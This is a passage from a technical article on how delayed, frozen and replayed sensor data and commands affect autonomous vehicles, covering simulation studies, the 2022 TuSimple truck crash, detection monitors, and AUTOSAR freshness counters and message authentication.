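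*Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of delaying the data on a vehicle's own position. The tests used OpenPlanner 2.5, a planner that also runs on an automated shuttle in Europe. It generates several parallel paths and gives each one a penalty based on factors such as collision risk and distance from the centre of the route. The vehicle takes the path with the lowest penalty.

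In the simulation, the vehicle started 25 metres behind a slower one travelling at 3 metres a second and overtook it at up to 6 metres a second. Position messages normally arrived about 50 times a second, but the researchers delayed these messages by 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 seconds during the overtaking manoeuvre. At 6 metres a second, the reported position would be 1.8 to 6 metres behind the true one. They ran 100 simulations for each delay and 300 with no delay.

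| Delay (s) | Runs ending in a collision | Runs completed successfully | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 51.6% | 3.8° |
| 0.3 | 20% | 51% | 4.2° |
| 0.6 | 21% | 47% | 4.8° |
| 1.0 | 41% | 29% | 7.0° |

The larger steering angles are consistent with a controller that keeps correcting for an old position, although the planner's switching between paths could also have contributed.

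Roberts and colleagues conclude that delays of up to about 0.6 seconds had a limited effect. The success rate supports this, but the collision rate rose more than fourfold with a delay of only 0.3 seconds. That increase may be overstated, because the published outcomes for the runs without a delay add up to only about 90%, while those for each delay add up to 100%. If the missing runs ended in collisions, the collision rate without a delay would be nearly 15%, and the rise to 41% with a one-second delay would still be large.

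Even without an attack, the planner completed only about half of its runs, and the researchers describe it as still in development. A planner with more safety margin might tolerate the same delay better, but the simulated vehicle was moving at only 6 metres a second. At 30 metres a second, a one-second delay would put the vehicle's position 30 metres out of date instead of 6.

### Delay in a model that plans from camera images

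Some newer systems use a single trained model to plan a path from camera images. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which each decision changes what the vehicle encounters next. They delayed the model's commands, so the vehicle carried out commands based on older images.

| Added delay | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 80.30 |
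| 100 ms | 75.62 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 |
| 1 s | 11.32 |

With a one-second delay, the vehicle successfully completed fewer than 1% of its routes. The study tested only one model in simulation, but it dates from November 2026, which suggests that newer planners can also be sensitive to delay.

Old images reduced the same model's performance much less on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene and the plan doesn't affect what happens next, so mistakes can't build up. The model's score fell only from 90.8 to 83.8 when the newest images it could use were two seconds old. It also had the car's current speed and the age of the images. The two scores measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to judge the danger of old data from recorded drives alone.

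SWIFT's normal operation also shows that some old data is useful. A large video model updates its representation of the scene once a second, and a smaller model combines this with current camera images ten times a second to plan a path. The larger model's output is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses it. On NAVSIM, when that output was 1.5 seconds old, the planner scored 90.9 with current images and 87.8 without them. Older information about the scene did little harm as long as the planner accounted for its age and had current images.

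### The TuSimple crash

On April 6, 2022, an automated truck run by TuSimple, an American self-driving truck company, suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. It crossed part of the highway and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were on board, and nobody was hurt.

A self-driving TuSimple truck carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old, according to an internal company report described in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). The software should have erased the command but hadn't. According to the report, someone in the cab had switched on the automated driving system without properly restarting it first.

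The outdated item was a command rather than a sensor measurement, and no attack was involved. Fresh sensor data would not have prevented the turn if the truck could still carry out an old command. At 65 miles an hour, the speed mentioned in the newspaper's report, a truck travels 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so a turn that suited the road when the software calculated it could be wrong by the time the truck made it.

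TuSimple initially blamed "human error" by the people in the truck. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company's report to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. In it, TuSimple said that the computer had not been initialised and that nobody should have tried to activate the system. The company also said that the safety driver had taken over the steering and limited the damage to a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit.

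Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that blaming the entire accident on human error was misleading, because the automated system had turned the wheel and common safeguards would have prevented the crash. In their view, a safety driver should never be able to switch on a system that isn't working properly. They also said the truck should reject commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old and should never turn so sharply at 65 miles an hour. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at the university, called the company's testing on public roads "highly unsafe".

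The proposed age limit is much shorter than the half-second that He and Shi measured from perception to decision, but it applies to the age of the command itself. When a controller produces a new command every few hundredths of a second, there is little reason to use an old one.

TuSimple grounded its automated fleet, began a review, and then changed the software so that nobody could switch on the automated system unless it was fully functional. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking, investigated and closed the case without a penalty, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The company said that NHTSA had declined to open a separate investigation. By then, TuSimple had acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible.

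## Why stale data can be harder to detect than corrupted data

A steering command that is two and a half minutes old, like the one in the TuSimple crash, can look exactly like a new one. Old sensor data can also look new. It was correct when the sensor recorded it, so it can pass checks that would catch an altered value. This suggests that stale data is harder to detect than corrupted data, but experiments confirm this only for some kinds of stale data.

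### Checks that old data passes

Suppose a radar measures a car 30 metres ahead, and the software keeps using that value for two seconds. The value passes a range check because the radar can measure 30 metres, and it passes a check for sudden jumps because it hasn't changed. A plausibility check, which compares the parts of a message with one another, finds no conflict because they all come from the same moment. The measurement noise is also normal because a real sensor produced it. An attacker who invents a value has to make it pass all these checks and give it realistic noise.

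A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, so it is still valid if an attacker records the message and sends it again. Authentication also can't show that the sender's data was right. For this reason, researchers built *VeReMi Extension* (2020), a dataset for testing methods that look for wrong information in authenticated vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages, which vehicles exchange by radio with one another and with roadside equipment.

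*Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) tested a detector on Modbus TCP, a protocol for industrial equipment. The detector examined each packet separately and caught more than 94% of the packets in six types of attack, including false data injection, but only 7.9% of replayed packets. The paper calls replay "structurally undetectable" by this method because a replayed packet is a copy of a legitimate one. The test left out delayed responses because only their timing is wrong. The network was not in a vehicle, but the same limit applies to any check that examines one message at a time.

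Shahriar and colleagues similarly argue that three published defences for automated driving may miss stale data. PercepGuard checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its type, but cars in an old LiDAR scan still move like cars. Connecting the Dots looks for objects that don't belong in a scene, but an old scene is still normal. PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors, but a short delay may not cause an obvious conflict. The researchers inferred this from how the defences work and did not test it by experiment.

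### When the content cannot reveal the age

Comparing successive messages can reveal a freeze only if something should have changed between them. If a vehicle is waiting on an empty street, a frozen image and a live one show the same scene. The freeze does no harm until a pedestrian steps into the road and doesn't appear in the frozen image.

The same can happen at speed. In the earlier braking example, the frozen gap measurement and the gap predicted from it both stay at 45 metres while the leader brakes. If the follower holds its speed, comparing the two would not reveal the freeze before the collision.

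To detect the freeze, the follower needs other current information, which could come from a clock, the vehicle's own movement or a second sensor.

### Identical frames

Random noise makes most sensor readings differ slightly even when the scene doesn't change. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ and the sensor reports values in steps of q, where q is much smaller than σ. The probability that two readings of an unchanged quantity are identical is then about

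q / (2√π σ) ≈ 0.28 q/σ.

For a LiDAR with 2 centimetres of noise that records distance in steps of 1 millimetre, the chance that a single point repeats exactly is about 1.4%. If the noise is independent between points, the chance that ten points all repeat exactly is less than one in a billion billion. A LiDAR frame has many thousands of points, so an exact repeat is strong evidence that the frame is a copy.

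This test takes little computation and would catch the repeated camera frames that Possenti and colleagues use to imitate a failed camera. It must compare successive messages rather than successive readings of the buffer, because a controller normally reads each LiDAR frame several times.

Identical readings are much weaker evidence of frozen data when a signal is coarsely rounded. If a car reports its speed in whole kilometres per hour and the noise is only 0.1 kilometres per hour, a car travelling at a steady 50 will report 50 almost every time. A minute of identical readings could mean that cruise control is on. Signals such as the selected gear may stay the same for even longer.

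The test also fails if an attacker replays a recording, because each recorded frame contains its own noise and differs from the one before. The receiver could recognise the replayed frames only if it had stored the originals. A delayed stream also passes the test, because each frame arrives only once.

### Checking against the vehicle's own motion

A vehicle can measure its own movement with wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. If it travels at 10 metres a second and its LiDAR produces 10 frames a second, stationary objects straight ahead should be 1 metre closer in each new frame. If a frame repeats, they stay at the same distance. The 1-metre discrepancy is 50 times the 2-centimetre noise in the example, so the vehicle can detect even one repeated frame.

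The check becomes weaker as the vehicle slows. At 0.1 metres a second, objects should move only 1 centimetre between frames. That is less than the noise in a single point, so the software has to combine many points or wait for more frames. When the vehicle is standing still, the check can't detect a freeze.

The check also needs stationary objects in the data. A camera image or LiDAR frame usually contains the road surface and buildings, but a message with only the distance to the car ahead does not. That distance can stay the same even when the data is fresh, so the check works best on raw sensor data.

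A constant delay is harder to detect because objects still move from frame to frame. If the LiDAR data is half a second late and the vehicle is travelling at a steady 10 metres a second, objects move the expected 1 metre between frames taken 0.1 seconds apart. The delay becomes visible when the vehicle changes speed or direction. If the vehicle has been braking at 4 metres per second squared for at least half a second, the delayed frames come from when it was 2 metres a second faster, so objects move 0.2 metres too far between frames. A replayed recording could also go undetected if it was made at the same speed on a similar straight road.

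Shahriar and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but did not test them.

### Residual monitors

A residual monitor compares each measurement with the value a model expected and raises an alarm if the difference is unusually large. For a single signal, the common chi-squared (χ²) version calculates

g = r²/S,

where r is the residual and S is its normal variance. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the designer accepts alarms on 1% of normal readings, the alarm sounds when r is more than about 2.6 standard deviations from zero.

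Repeated measurements can be hard to detect because the model may adapt to them. The table continues the earlier example of a simple tracking filter, in which a car was travelling at 10 metres a second when its measured position froze.

| Repeated frames | True error of the frozen position (m) | Size of the residual (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.57 |
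| 10 | 10 | 0.31 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5 metres, the monitor would raise alarms for the first eight frames and then stop, even though the position error was still growing. By then the filter's estimate of the car's speed has fallen almost to zero, so its predicted position is close to the frozen measurement. If the car had been moving at 2 metres a second, the residual would have peaked at 0.29 metres and the monitor would never have raised an alarm.

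A vehicle should therefore not treat the end of a residual alarm as evidence that the sensor has recovered.

### Withheld, held and replayed data in a lane-keeping test

Krotofil and colleagues describe denial-of-service attacks as "easy to detect". That is true when messages stop arriving, if the receiver expects them at regular intervals and checks for them. The industrial equipment described earlier often failed to do this. The second most common finding in tests of that equipment was a lack of replay protection, so an attacker could resend old messages.

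In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (November 2026) directly compare stale and corrupted data by simulating a small electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 kilometres an hour. Each attack targeted only the vehicle's measured sideways position, for the last 9.6 seconds of a 12-second run. The vehicle's heading and rate of turn were still reported correctly.

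The researchers tested seven monitors. Five were neural networks that had learned the normal relationship between the three signals and raised an alarm when they couldn't reconstruct the current values accurately. The other two were a χ² residual monitor and a liveness monitor, which only checks whether a message is present. The table gives the percentage of readings during each attack that raised an alarm. The researchers set the alarm thresholds to allow alarms on 1% of readings in normal driving.

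| Attack on the position signal | Five learned detectors | χ² residual monitor | Liveness monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Held at its last value | 61.1–66.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Replaced with an earlier recording | 65.4–79.2 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Replaced with random values | 98.7–99.9 | 79.2 | 0 |
| Replaced with a carefully crafted false signal | 1.6–2.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

In their summary, ud din and Ahmed give alarm rates of 66% to 100% for the conventional attacks, which are the first four in the table. Each rate comes from the monitor that did best on that attack, and no single monitor achieved them all. The learned detectors missed withheld data completely because there was no position value to reconstruct. The liveness monitor detected withheld data immediately but missed every attack in which messages kept arriving.

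When the position was held or replayed, it no longer matched the heading and rate of turn, and the learned detectors could pick up this mismatch. The χ² monitor performed much worse, probably because its filter adapted to the old values, as in the tracking example.

Random values raised more alarms than held or replayed ones, which partly supports the claim that stale data is harder to detect than corrupted data. But the crafted signal was by far the hardest to detect. It followed the movement that the monitors expected, with a small error that grew gradually. The vehicle strayed up to 1.25 metres from its intended path, beyond the 0.9-metre limit, and was outside its lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds.

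The crafted signal also took more work, because the attacker had to record normal driving and be able to rewrite the signal in transit. On a standard scale of attacker effort, the researchers gave both the crafted signal and replay 8 points, compared with 1 for withholding or holding the value. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, the crafted signal and all four conventional attacks would still receive the same maximum risk rating, because the calculation doesn't include how easily a monitor can detect an attack.

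A detector with a high alarm rate may still warn late. When the attack held the position reading constant, the vehicle was outside its lane for 8.96 seconds, so it must have left the lane within about 0.6 seconds of the attack's start. A detector that raised an alarm on 65% of readings could have started as late as 3.4 seconds into the attack. The learned detectors may have responded partly to the extreme movements of a vehicle that had already left the road.

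Those movements were also unrealistic. The simulation put the vehicle 64 metres from its intended path, although a vehicle at that speed travels only 53 metres in 9.6 seconds. The alarm rates for held data may therefore be higher than they would be for a real vehicle.

False alarms are another problem. The simulation took 1,000 readings a second, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about ten false alarms every second. A practical system would have to combine many readings before it reacted, which could delay the warning.

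In this test, withholding the position data did much less harm than supplying an old value that looked current, and the missing data was easier to detect. The vehicle's software estimated the missing position from a model, so the vehicle strayed no more than 1.02 metres from its path and spent about one second outside the lane.

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026), a companion study from October, reports higher detection rates for two of the same detectors, CANet and INDRA. They detected 98% to 99% of held data and 88% to 99% of replayed data. CANet detected 17.6% of missing messages and INDRA detected 100%, whereas both detected none in the November test. How well detectors catch missing data may depend heavily on how a test represents the gap.

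The October study also found that detectors comparing several signals caught about a quarter of the readings in another crafted attack, while those monitoring only the attacked signal caught 0.1%. Comparing signals can therefore help detect false data as well as stale data, though here it missed most of the false readings.

### Comparing the camera with the LiDAR

Shahriar and colleagues built a detector for their DejaVu attack, which compares the content of camera and LiDAR frames. The detector converts each frame into a list of numbers, so that frames showing the same scene produce similar lists. It then compares each of the three latest camera frames with each of the three latest LiDAR frames, which gives nine similarity scores. A one-class support vector machine, trained only on normal data, flags unusual patterns in these scores.

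They trained the detector on half of the attack-free test data and added attacks to the other half to test it. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
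|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| nuScenes | 0.985 | 0.881 |

Constant delays are easier to detect than random ones because the mismatch persists. Random delays sometimes leave the frames correctly matched for a short time, and their mismatches can look like normal timing variation. Random delays can also do more damage, as they did in the earlier tracking test.

An AUC of 0.968 shows that content can reveal old data, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise false alarms in use. At 10 camera–LiDAR pairs a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the detector may not work as well in unfamiliar driving conditions or against attackers who adapt to it.

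Comparing the camera with the LiDAR wouldn't reveal an equal delay in both, because their frames would still match. The detector might have a better chance of noticing if both sensors froze while the vehicle was moving. All three camera frames would be identical, as would all three LiDAR frames, so all nine camera-LiDAR pairs would get the same score. Normally, frames from the same moment should match better than frames from different moments.

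### An outdated setting in a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another automatically and share data by radio. Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO*, simulated a platoon of 12 vehicles. A roadside link sent the vehicles different settings for highway driving, with a target gap of 0.5 seconds, and urban driving, with a target gap of 1.3 seconds. In one test, an attacker blocked the link to vehicle 8 as the platoon moved from highway to urban driving. Vehicle 8 kept its highway setting and followed too closely.

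The detector compared each vehicle's measured gap, y, with the gap ŷ that a model expected. It also subtracted the error of the vehicle in front, to help identify which vehicle was affected:

residual of vehicle i = max[0, (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ₋₁ − ŷᵢ₋₁)²].

In urban driving, the detector raised an alarm when this value reached 1, which meant an error of 1 metre in the gap if the vehicle in front behaved as expected. The detector flagged vehicle 8 within 5 seconds, and a further test took up to 8 more seconds to confirm that the roadside link was involved.

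False data took slightly longer to detect than stale data. The alarm came within 6 seconds for a false setting and within 8 seconds for false data from another vehicle. But the researchers ran the three tests in different driving conditions and with different alarm thresholds, so the times aren't a fair comparison and don't disprove the claim that stale data is harder to detect.

The detector also received the new setting directly from the platoon's central controller, but vehicle 8 did not. A detector inside vehicle 8 that relied on the blocked link would have checked the gap against the old setting and might have raised no alarm. The attack would also have been harder to detect if the attacker had blocked the link earlier, while the highway setting was still correct, because the gap would have looked normal until the platoon reached urban traffic.

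Even a warning 5 seconds into a freeze would be too late in the earlier braking example, where a freeze of more than 1.5 seconds led to a collision.

### Delayed and replayed V2X messages

The VeReMi Extension dataset contains simulated messages in which vehicles broadcast their position and speed. *MistralBSM* (2024), which uses the dataset, describes the delayed messages as correct information sent late and the replayed messages as copies of another vehicle's messages. The dataset's denial-of-service attacks send too many messages, so they don't test whether a detector can detect missing ones.

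Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, compared a detector trained by reinforcement learning with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The table gives their F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

| Fault in the messages | Reinforcement learning | XGBoost |
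|---|---|---|
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Position never changes | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Position shifted by a constant amount | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Correct data sent late | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Delayed data was the hardest for both methods to detect, which is consistent with the claim. A position that never changed was much easier to detect, probably because it conflicted with the speed in the same messages. When a whole message is delayed, its position and speed still agree.

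This result reversed when the researchers removed 20% of the values at random. The reinforcement-learning detector's score for unchanging positions dropped from 0.98 to 0.58, while its score for delayed messages fell only from 0.82 to 0.78.

*FAST-IDS* (2025) used the same dataset to test whether a detector could identify the type of attack. The detector identified 65% of delayed sequences and 54% of replayed ones, compared with 100% of those with random positions or speeds. But it identified only 61% of sequences with a random error added to the position, so some corrupted data was just as difficult to identify. These figures apply to sequences that an earlier stage had already marked as suspicious, so a wrong label doesn't necessarily mean the system missed the attack.

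Detection rates for the same attacks also vary widely between detectors. Four other detectors in the FAST-IDS comparison identified between 8.5% and nearly 100% of delayed messages, and between 62% and nearly 100% of replayed ones. Delayed data can therefore be detected in this dataset, although a detector may have to learn its particular pattern. When ten attack types were left out of training, FAST-IDS flagged only 50% of delayed messages as unfamiliar, the lowest figure of the ten, compared with 82% of replayed messages.

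Such results can be hard to compare when they come from different training and test data. *VeReMi NextGen*, a 2026 dataset, provides fixed training, validation and test sets to make comparison easier.

### When stale data is harder to detect

How hard it is to detect stale data depends on what the receiver gets and what else it can measure. The table compares three simple checks.

| What the receiver gets | Check for missing messages | Identical-frame test | Own-motion check |
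|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Detects the gap if messages should arrive regularly | Has nothing to compare | Has nothing to compare |
| The same noisy frame repeatedly | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the vehicle is moving |
| The same coarsely rounded value repeatedly | Misses it | Unreliable | Works only if the vehicle's motion should change the value |
| Genuine frames with a constant delay | Misses them | Misses them | Works when the vehicle changes speed or direction |
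| A recording from another time | Misses it | Misses it | Works if the recorded motion differs from the current motion |

Delayed and replayed data is usually harder to detect than randomly altered data because it arrives at the normal rate and varies naturally. To a lesser extent, this also applies to a frozen value that would normally stay constant, such as the gap between two cars travelling at the same speed.

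Stale data isn't harder to detect than corrupted data when a stream simply stops, provided the receiver checks for missing messages. Corrupted data can be harder to detect if an attacker crafts a false signal to match the vehicle's expected movement, but this requires much more access than interrupting a stream.

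## Freshness checks: timeouts, counters and authenticated time

Delayed and replayed data can look normal, so a receiver also needs checks that don't depend on a message's content. A freshness check uses information about the message, such as its arrival time, timestamp or place in a sequence.

### Arrival timeouts

With an arrival timeout, the receiver restarts a timer whenever a message arrives and declares the stream lost if the timer reaches a set limit. The check needs only the receiver's own clock. It detects a stream that has stopped, but it doesn't detect old data in messages that arrive on time.

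If the AUTOSAR software described earlier replaces a missing value when the timeout expires, the substitute should be a value that the sensor never reports as a measurement. For a distance sensor that measures up to 200 metres, a substitute of 200 would indicate an empty road, so the software should instead use a reserved code outside the measuring range to show that the distance is unknown.

ROS 2 has two related settings, deadline and liveliness. A deadline is the longest acceptable gap between messages on a stream, and ROS 2 notifies the program when a gap exceeds it. Liveliness shows whether the sending program is still running. In automatic mode, ROS 2 renews the liveliness signal itself, so a LiDAR driver can count as alive after its sensor has stopped. In manual mode, the driver has to renew the signal, and a developer can program the driver to do so only when a new frame arrives.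 Neither setting has a time limit unless the developer chooses one.

### How long to wait

A short timeout gives an early warning but also raises alarms over ordinary losses. Suppose a LiDAR delivers 10 frames a second and 1% of them fail to arrive, independently of one another. If the receiver raises an alarm after k misses in a row, the number of alarms per hour is

36,000 × (1 − p) × pᵏ,

where 36,000 is the number of frames in an hour and p is 0.01. The factor pᵏ is the probability of k misses in a row. The factor (1 − p) is the probability that the frame before them arrived, so that the formula counts each gap only once.

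An alarm that triggers after two misses goes off about 3.6 times an hour, and one that triggers after three goes off about once in 28 hours. The three-miss rate may be acceptable for one stream on one car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would have about 36 such alarms daily.

Real losses often come in bursts, because congestion or a restarting program affects many frames in a row. The flooded positioning receiver in Stübler and colleagues' experiment, for example, had gaps that lasted seconds. If r is the probability that a frame goes missing when the one before it did, the number of alarms per hour becomes

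36,000 × p × (1 − r) × rᵏ⁻¹.

Bursts that average five frames correspond to r = 0.8. The table compares them with independent losses at the same overall loss rate of 1%. The ages are based on the usual delivery delay of 50 milliseconds and an alarm as soon as the last frame is overdue.

| Misses before the alarm | Age of the newest data (ms) | Alarms with independent losses | Alarms with bursts |
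|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 3.6 an hour | 58 an hour |
| 3 | 350 | One in 28 hours | 46 an hour |
| 4 | 450 | One in 117 days | 37 an hour |
| 10 | 1,050 | Practically never | 10 an hour |

Waiting for a third miss would make alarms a hundred times rarer if losses were independent, but with these bursts it removes only a fifth of the alarms. Reducing alarms to about one in 28 hours would mean waiting for 35 misses, or 3.5 seconds.

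The car may not have that long, because in the earlier braking example the longest safe freeze was 1.0 seconds, or 0.375 seconds if the car ahead had stronger brakes. An alarm after three misses is just soon enough for the shorter limit, but one after four is too late.

No timeout in the table therefore reacts fast enough for the harder case while also keeping alarms rare enough during bursts. The burst alarms are correct, because the data is old when they occur. An engineer has to make the bursts rarer or choose a first response mild enough to happen often. To set a timeout, the engineer needs to know how long the gaps last on the actual vehicle as well as the average loss rate.

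### Maximum age by timestamp

A maximum-age check subtracts a message's timestamp from the current time and rejects the data if the result exceeds a limit. In the running example, the newest data is normally between 50 and 150 milliseconds old, and it reaches 250 milliseconds after one missing frame. A limit of 300 milliseconds would tolerate one missing frame but not two.

This check detects genuine data that arrives late. If the delivery delay rises from 50 to 550 milliseconds, every frame is older than the limit when it arrives. An arrival timeout can detect only the one longer gap between frames when the delay begins.

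The receiver has to repeat the check each time it uses the data. A frame that is 50 milliseconds old on arrival passes. If the stream then stops, a check that runs only on arrival never runs again, and the controller could go on using that frame indefinitely.

ROS 2's lifespan setting discards a message that becomes too old before the receiver gets it. Like the other settings, it has no limit by default. With a lifespan of 300 milliseconds, a stream that is 550 milliseconds late would deliver nothing, and a deadline could then detect the silence. But the lifespan starts when a program publishes the message, not when the sensor takes the measurement, so an old frame gets a new lifespan if a program publishes it again. The setting also can't remove a frame that the receiving program has already stored.

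A maximum-age check also depends on an honest timestamp and on clocks that agree.

### Sequence counters

Sequence counters need no shared clock. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) uses them in its end-to-end protection for safety-related messages between a vehicle's computers. The sending software adds control data to each message for the receiving software to check. Besides the counter, this data typically includes an identifier for the kind of message and a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum that reveals accidental changes.

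The sender raises the counter by one with each message. The receiver then subtracts the previous counter value from the new one.

| What the receiver finds | Result |
|---|---|
| No new message | No new data |
| Difference of 0 | Repeated |
| Difference of 1 | OK |
| Difference above 1, up to a set maximum | OK, but some messages lost |
| Difference above the maximum | Wrong sequence |

AUTOSAR also describes a simpler alive counter. The receiver checks only that the counter's value has changed, which reveals a repeated message but not a missing one.

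One bad result doesn't have to invalidate the stream. The receiver can keep a window of recent results and mark the stream invalid when too few of them are OK. For a run of missing or out-of-sequence messages, AUTOSAR gives the detection time as

(window size − minimum number of OK results) × cycle time.

With a window of 10 results, a minimum of 7 and a cycle of 100 milliseconds, detection takes 300 milliseconds, counted from the first failed check to the fourth, not from the last measurement. In the running example, the newest data would be 450 milliseconds old by then, and detection would come too late for the harder braking case.

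AUTOSAR lists delay among the faults that a counter can detect, but a counter mainly detects the start of a delay. Suppose the delay suddenly rises from 50 to 550 milliseconds. The receiver checks for data every 100 milliseconds and finds nothing new five times in a row, so it marks the stream invalid. Messages then arrive at their normal rate, with correct counter values. After enough good results, the receiver marks the stream valid again, although the data is still half a second older than before.

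A delay that grows gradually may never invalidate the stream. If a growing queue adds 1 millisecond to the delay of each message, the delay increases by half a second over 500 messages, which take about 50 seconds to arrive. Only about five of the receiver's 505 checks in that time would find no new data, and they would be far apart.

These checks work only for regular traffic. AUTOSAR warns that the receiver may not detect loss or delay if either side does not run its part of the protection periodically. The protection only reports a result, so the receiving program still has to act on it.

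A gateway, which passes messages from one network to another, could hide a fault by giving an old message a new counter value. AUTOSAR's "forward" function is designed to prevent this. If the gateway receives a repeated message, it repeats the counter value when it forwards the message. If it receives a message out of sequence, it makes its own counter jump so that the next receiver also detects the fault. If it has received nothing new, the function returns an error instead of preparing a message.

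End-to-end protection is designed to detect faults, not attacks. Anyone who knows the format and can write to the network can calculate a valid CRC and choose the right counter value. Short counters also repeat, every 256 messages for an 8-bit counter, so a recorded message can have the value the receiver expects next.

### Where the counter starts

A counter protects data only from the point where the counter is added. In AUTOSAR's design, the counter rises with every request to send a message, whether or not the sender has a new measurement. If a program loses its camera input but keeps publishing results from the last image, its counter still rises normally.

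Placing the counter closer to the sensor reduces this gap. MIPI CSI-2, a common standard for connecting image sensors to processors, has a 16-bit field for a frame number at the start and end of each image. A receiver that reads the number can detect when something further along the link delivers the same frame twice.

The frame number is optional, and a sensor may leave it at zero or alternate it between 1 and 2. With alternating numbers, the receiver could detect one repeated or missing frame, but not the loss of two in a row, because the pattern would stay the same. Even a full counter doesn't help if the sensor resends the same image under a new number.

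### Authentication with a freshness value

The sender can protect the counter with a secret key to stop an attacker from changing it. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) adds a message authentication code, a short string of bits that the sender calculates from the key, the message, its identifier and a freshness value. The freshness value is a counter or timestamp that always increases. The receiver repeats the calculation with the freshness value it expects and rejects the message if the codes don't match.

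In-vehicle messages can be very short, so the sender may transmit only the last bits of the freshness value and the first bits of the code, but it still uses the complete freshness value to calculate the code. AUTOSAR defines three standard profiles.

| Profile | Freshness bits sent | Code bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | None | 24 |
| 3 | 4, from a 64-bit value | 28 |

Profile 2 uses no freshness value, so the receiver accepts replayed messages as authentic. AUTOSAR allows this profile only where the sender and receiver have no synchronised freshness value. The shortened codes are also easier to guess. A random guess at a 24-bit code has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right, and AUTOSAR cites US government guidance that codes of 64 bits or more are sufficient against guessing.

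When the sender transmits only the low part of a counter, the receiver has to reconstruct the upper part. Under AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024), the receiver leaves the upper part unchanged if the new low part is higher than the last accepted one. Otherwise, it assumes that the low part has passed its maximum and started again, so it adds one to the upper part.

Suppose the last accepted counter value was 1000 and the sender transmits only the lowest 8 bits. In hexadecimal, where each digit represents 4 bits, 1000 is 3E8. The sender transmits E8, and the receiver stores the 3. The table shows how the receiver handles different messages.

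| Message that arrives | Low byte | Value the receiver reconstructs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next message, 1001 | E9 | 1001 (3E9) | Accepted |
| A replay of message 1000 | E8 | 1256 (4E8) | Rejected |
| A replay of message 999 | E7 | 1255 (4E7) | Rejected |
| Message 1301, after 300 missing messages | 15 | 1045 (415) | Rejected at the first attempt |

When an attacker replays message 1000, its low byte, E8, is not higher than the last accepted one, so the receiver reads the counter as 1256. The sender calculated the code with 1000, so its code doesn't match the receiver's.

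Message 1301 is genuine and current, but the gap before it was too long for the receiver to reconstruct the message's counter correctly. With 8 bits, the receiver can lose up to 255 messages in a row and still reconstruct the next value. AUTOSAR lets the receiver try the next valid freshness value after a failure, up to a set number of attempts. A second attempt with 1301 (515 in hexadecimal) would succeed.

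Without a retry or some other way to resynchronise, the receiver would keep rejecting current messages after the interruption ended. At 100 messages a second, a 3-second interruption would be enough to cause this. Authentication can thus prolong the effects of a denial-of-service attack, and the risk grows as the sender transmits fewer freshness bits.

The complete counter must also not run out. AUTOSAR warns that if it reaches its maximum and stays there, the receiver can no longer detect replays. A 16-bit counter that increases 100 times a second would reach its maximum in about 11 minutes, so designers need a longer counter or one that restarts safely when a second counter increases.

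### A counter proves order, not age

Suppose message 1001 is held in the network for two seconds and no newer message arrives first. When it arrives with the low byte E9, the receiver correctly reconstructs 1001, and the code matches. If the following messages are equally late, they pass too. At 40 miles an hour, the vehicle would travel 36 metres before it could act on each message.

AUTOSAR says the code gives high confidence that data arrives "at the time in which it is intended for". A message counter alone can't guarantee that, because it shows that the message is genuine and newer than the last one accepted, but not when the sender created it.

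One of AUTOSAR's counter schemes, which Profile 3 uses, partly closes this gap. It combines a trip counter that rises each time the vehicle starts, a reset counter that rises at regular intervals, and a message counter that rises with every message. A master computer regularly sends the current trip and reset counters to the other computers.

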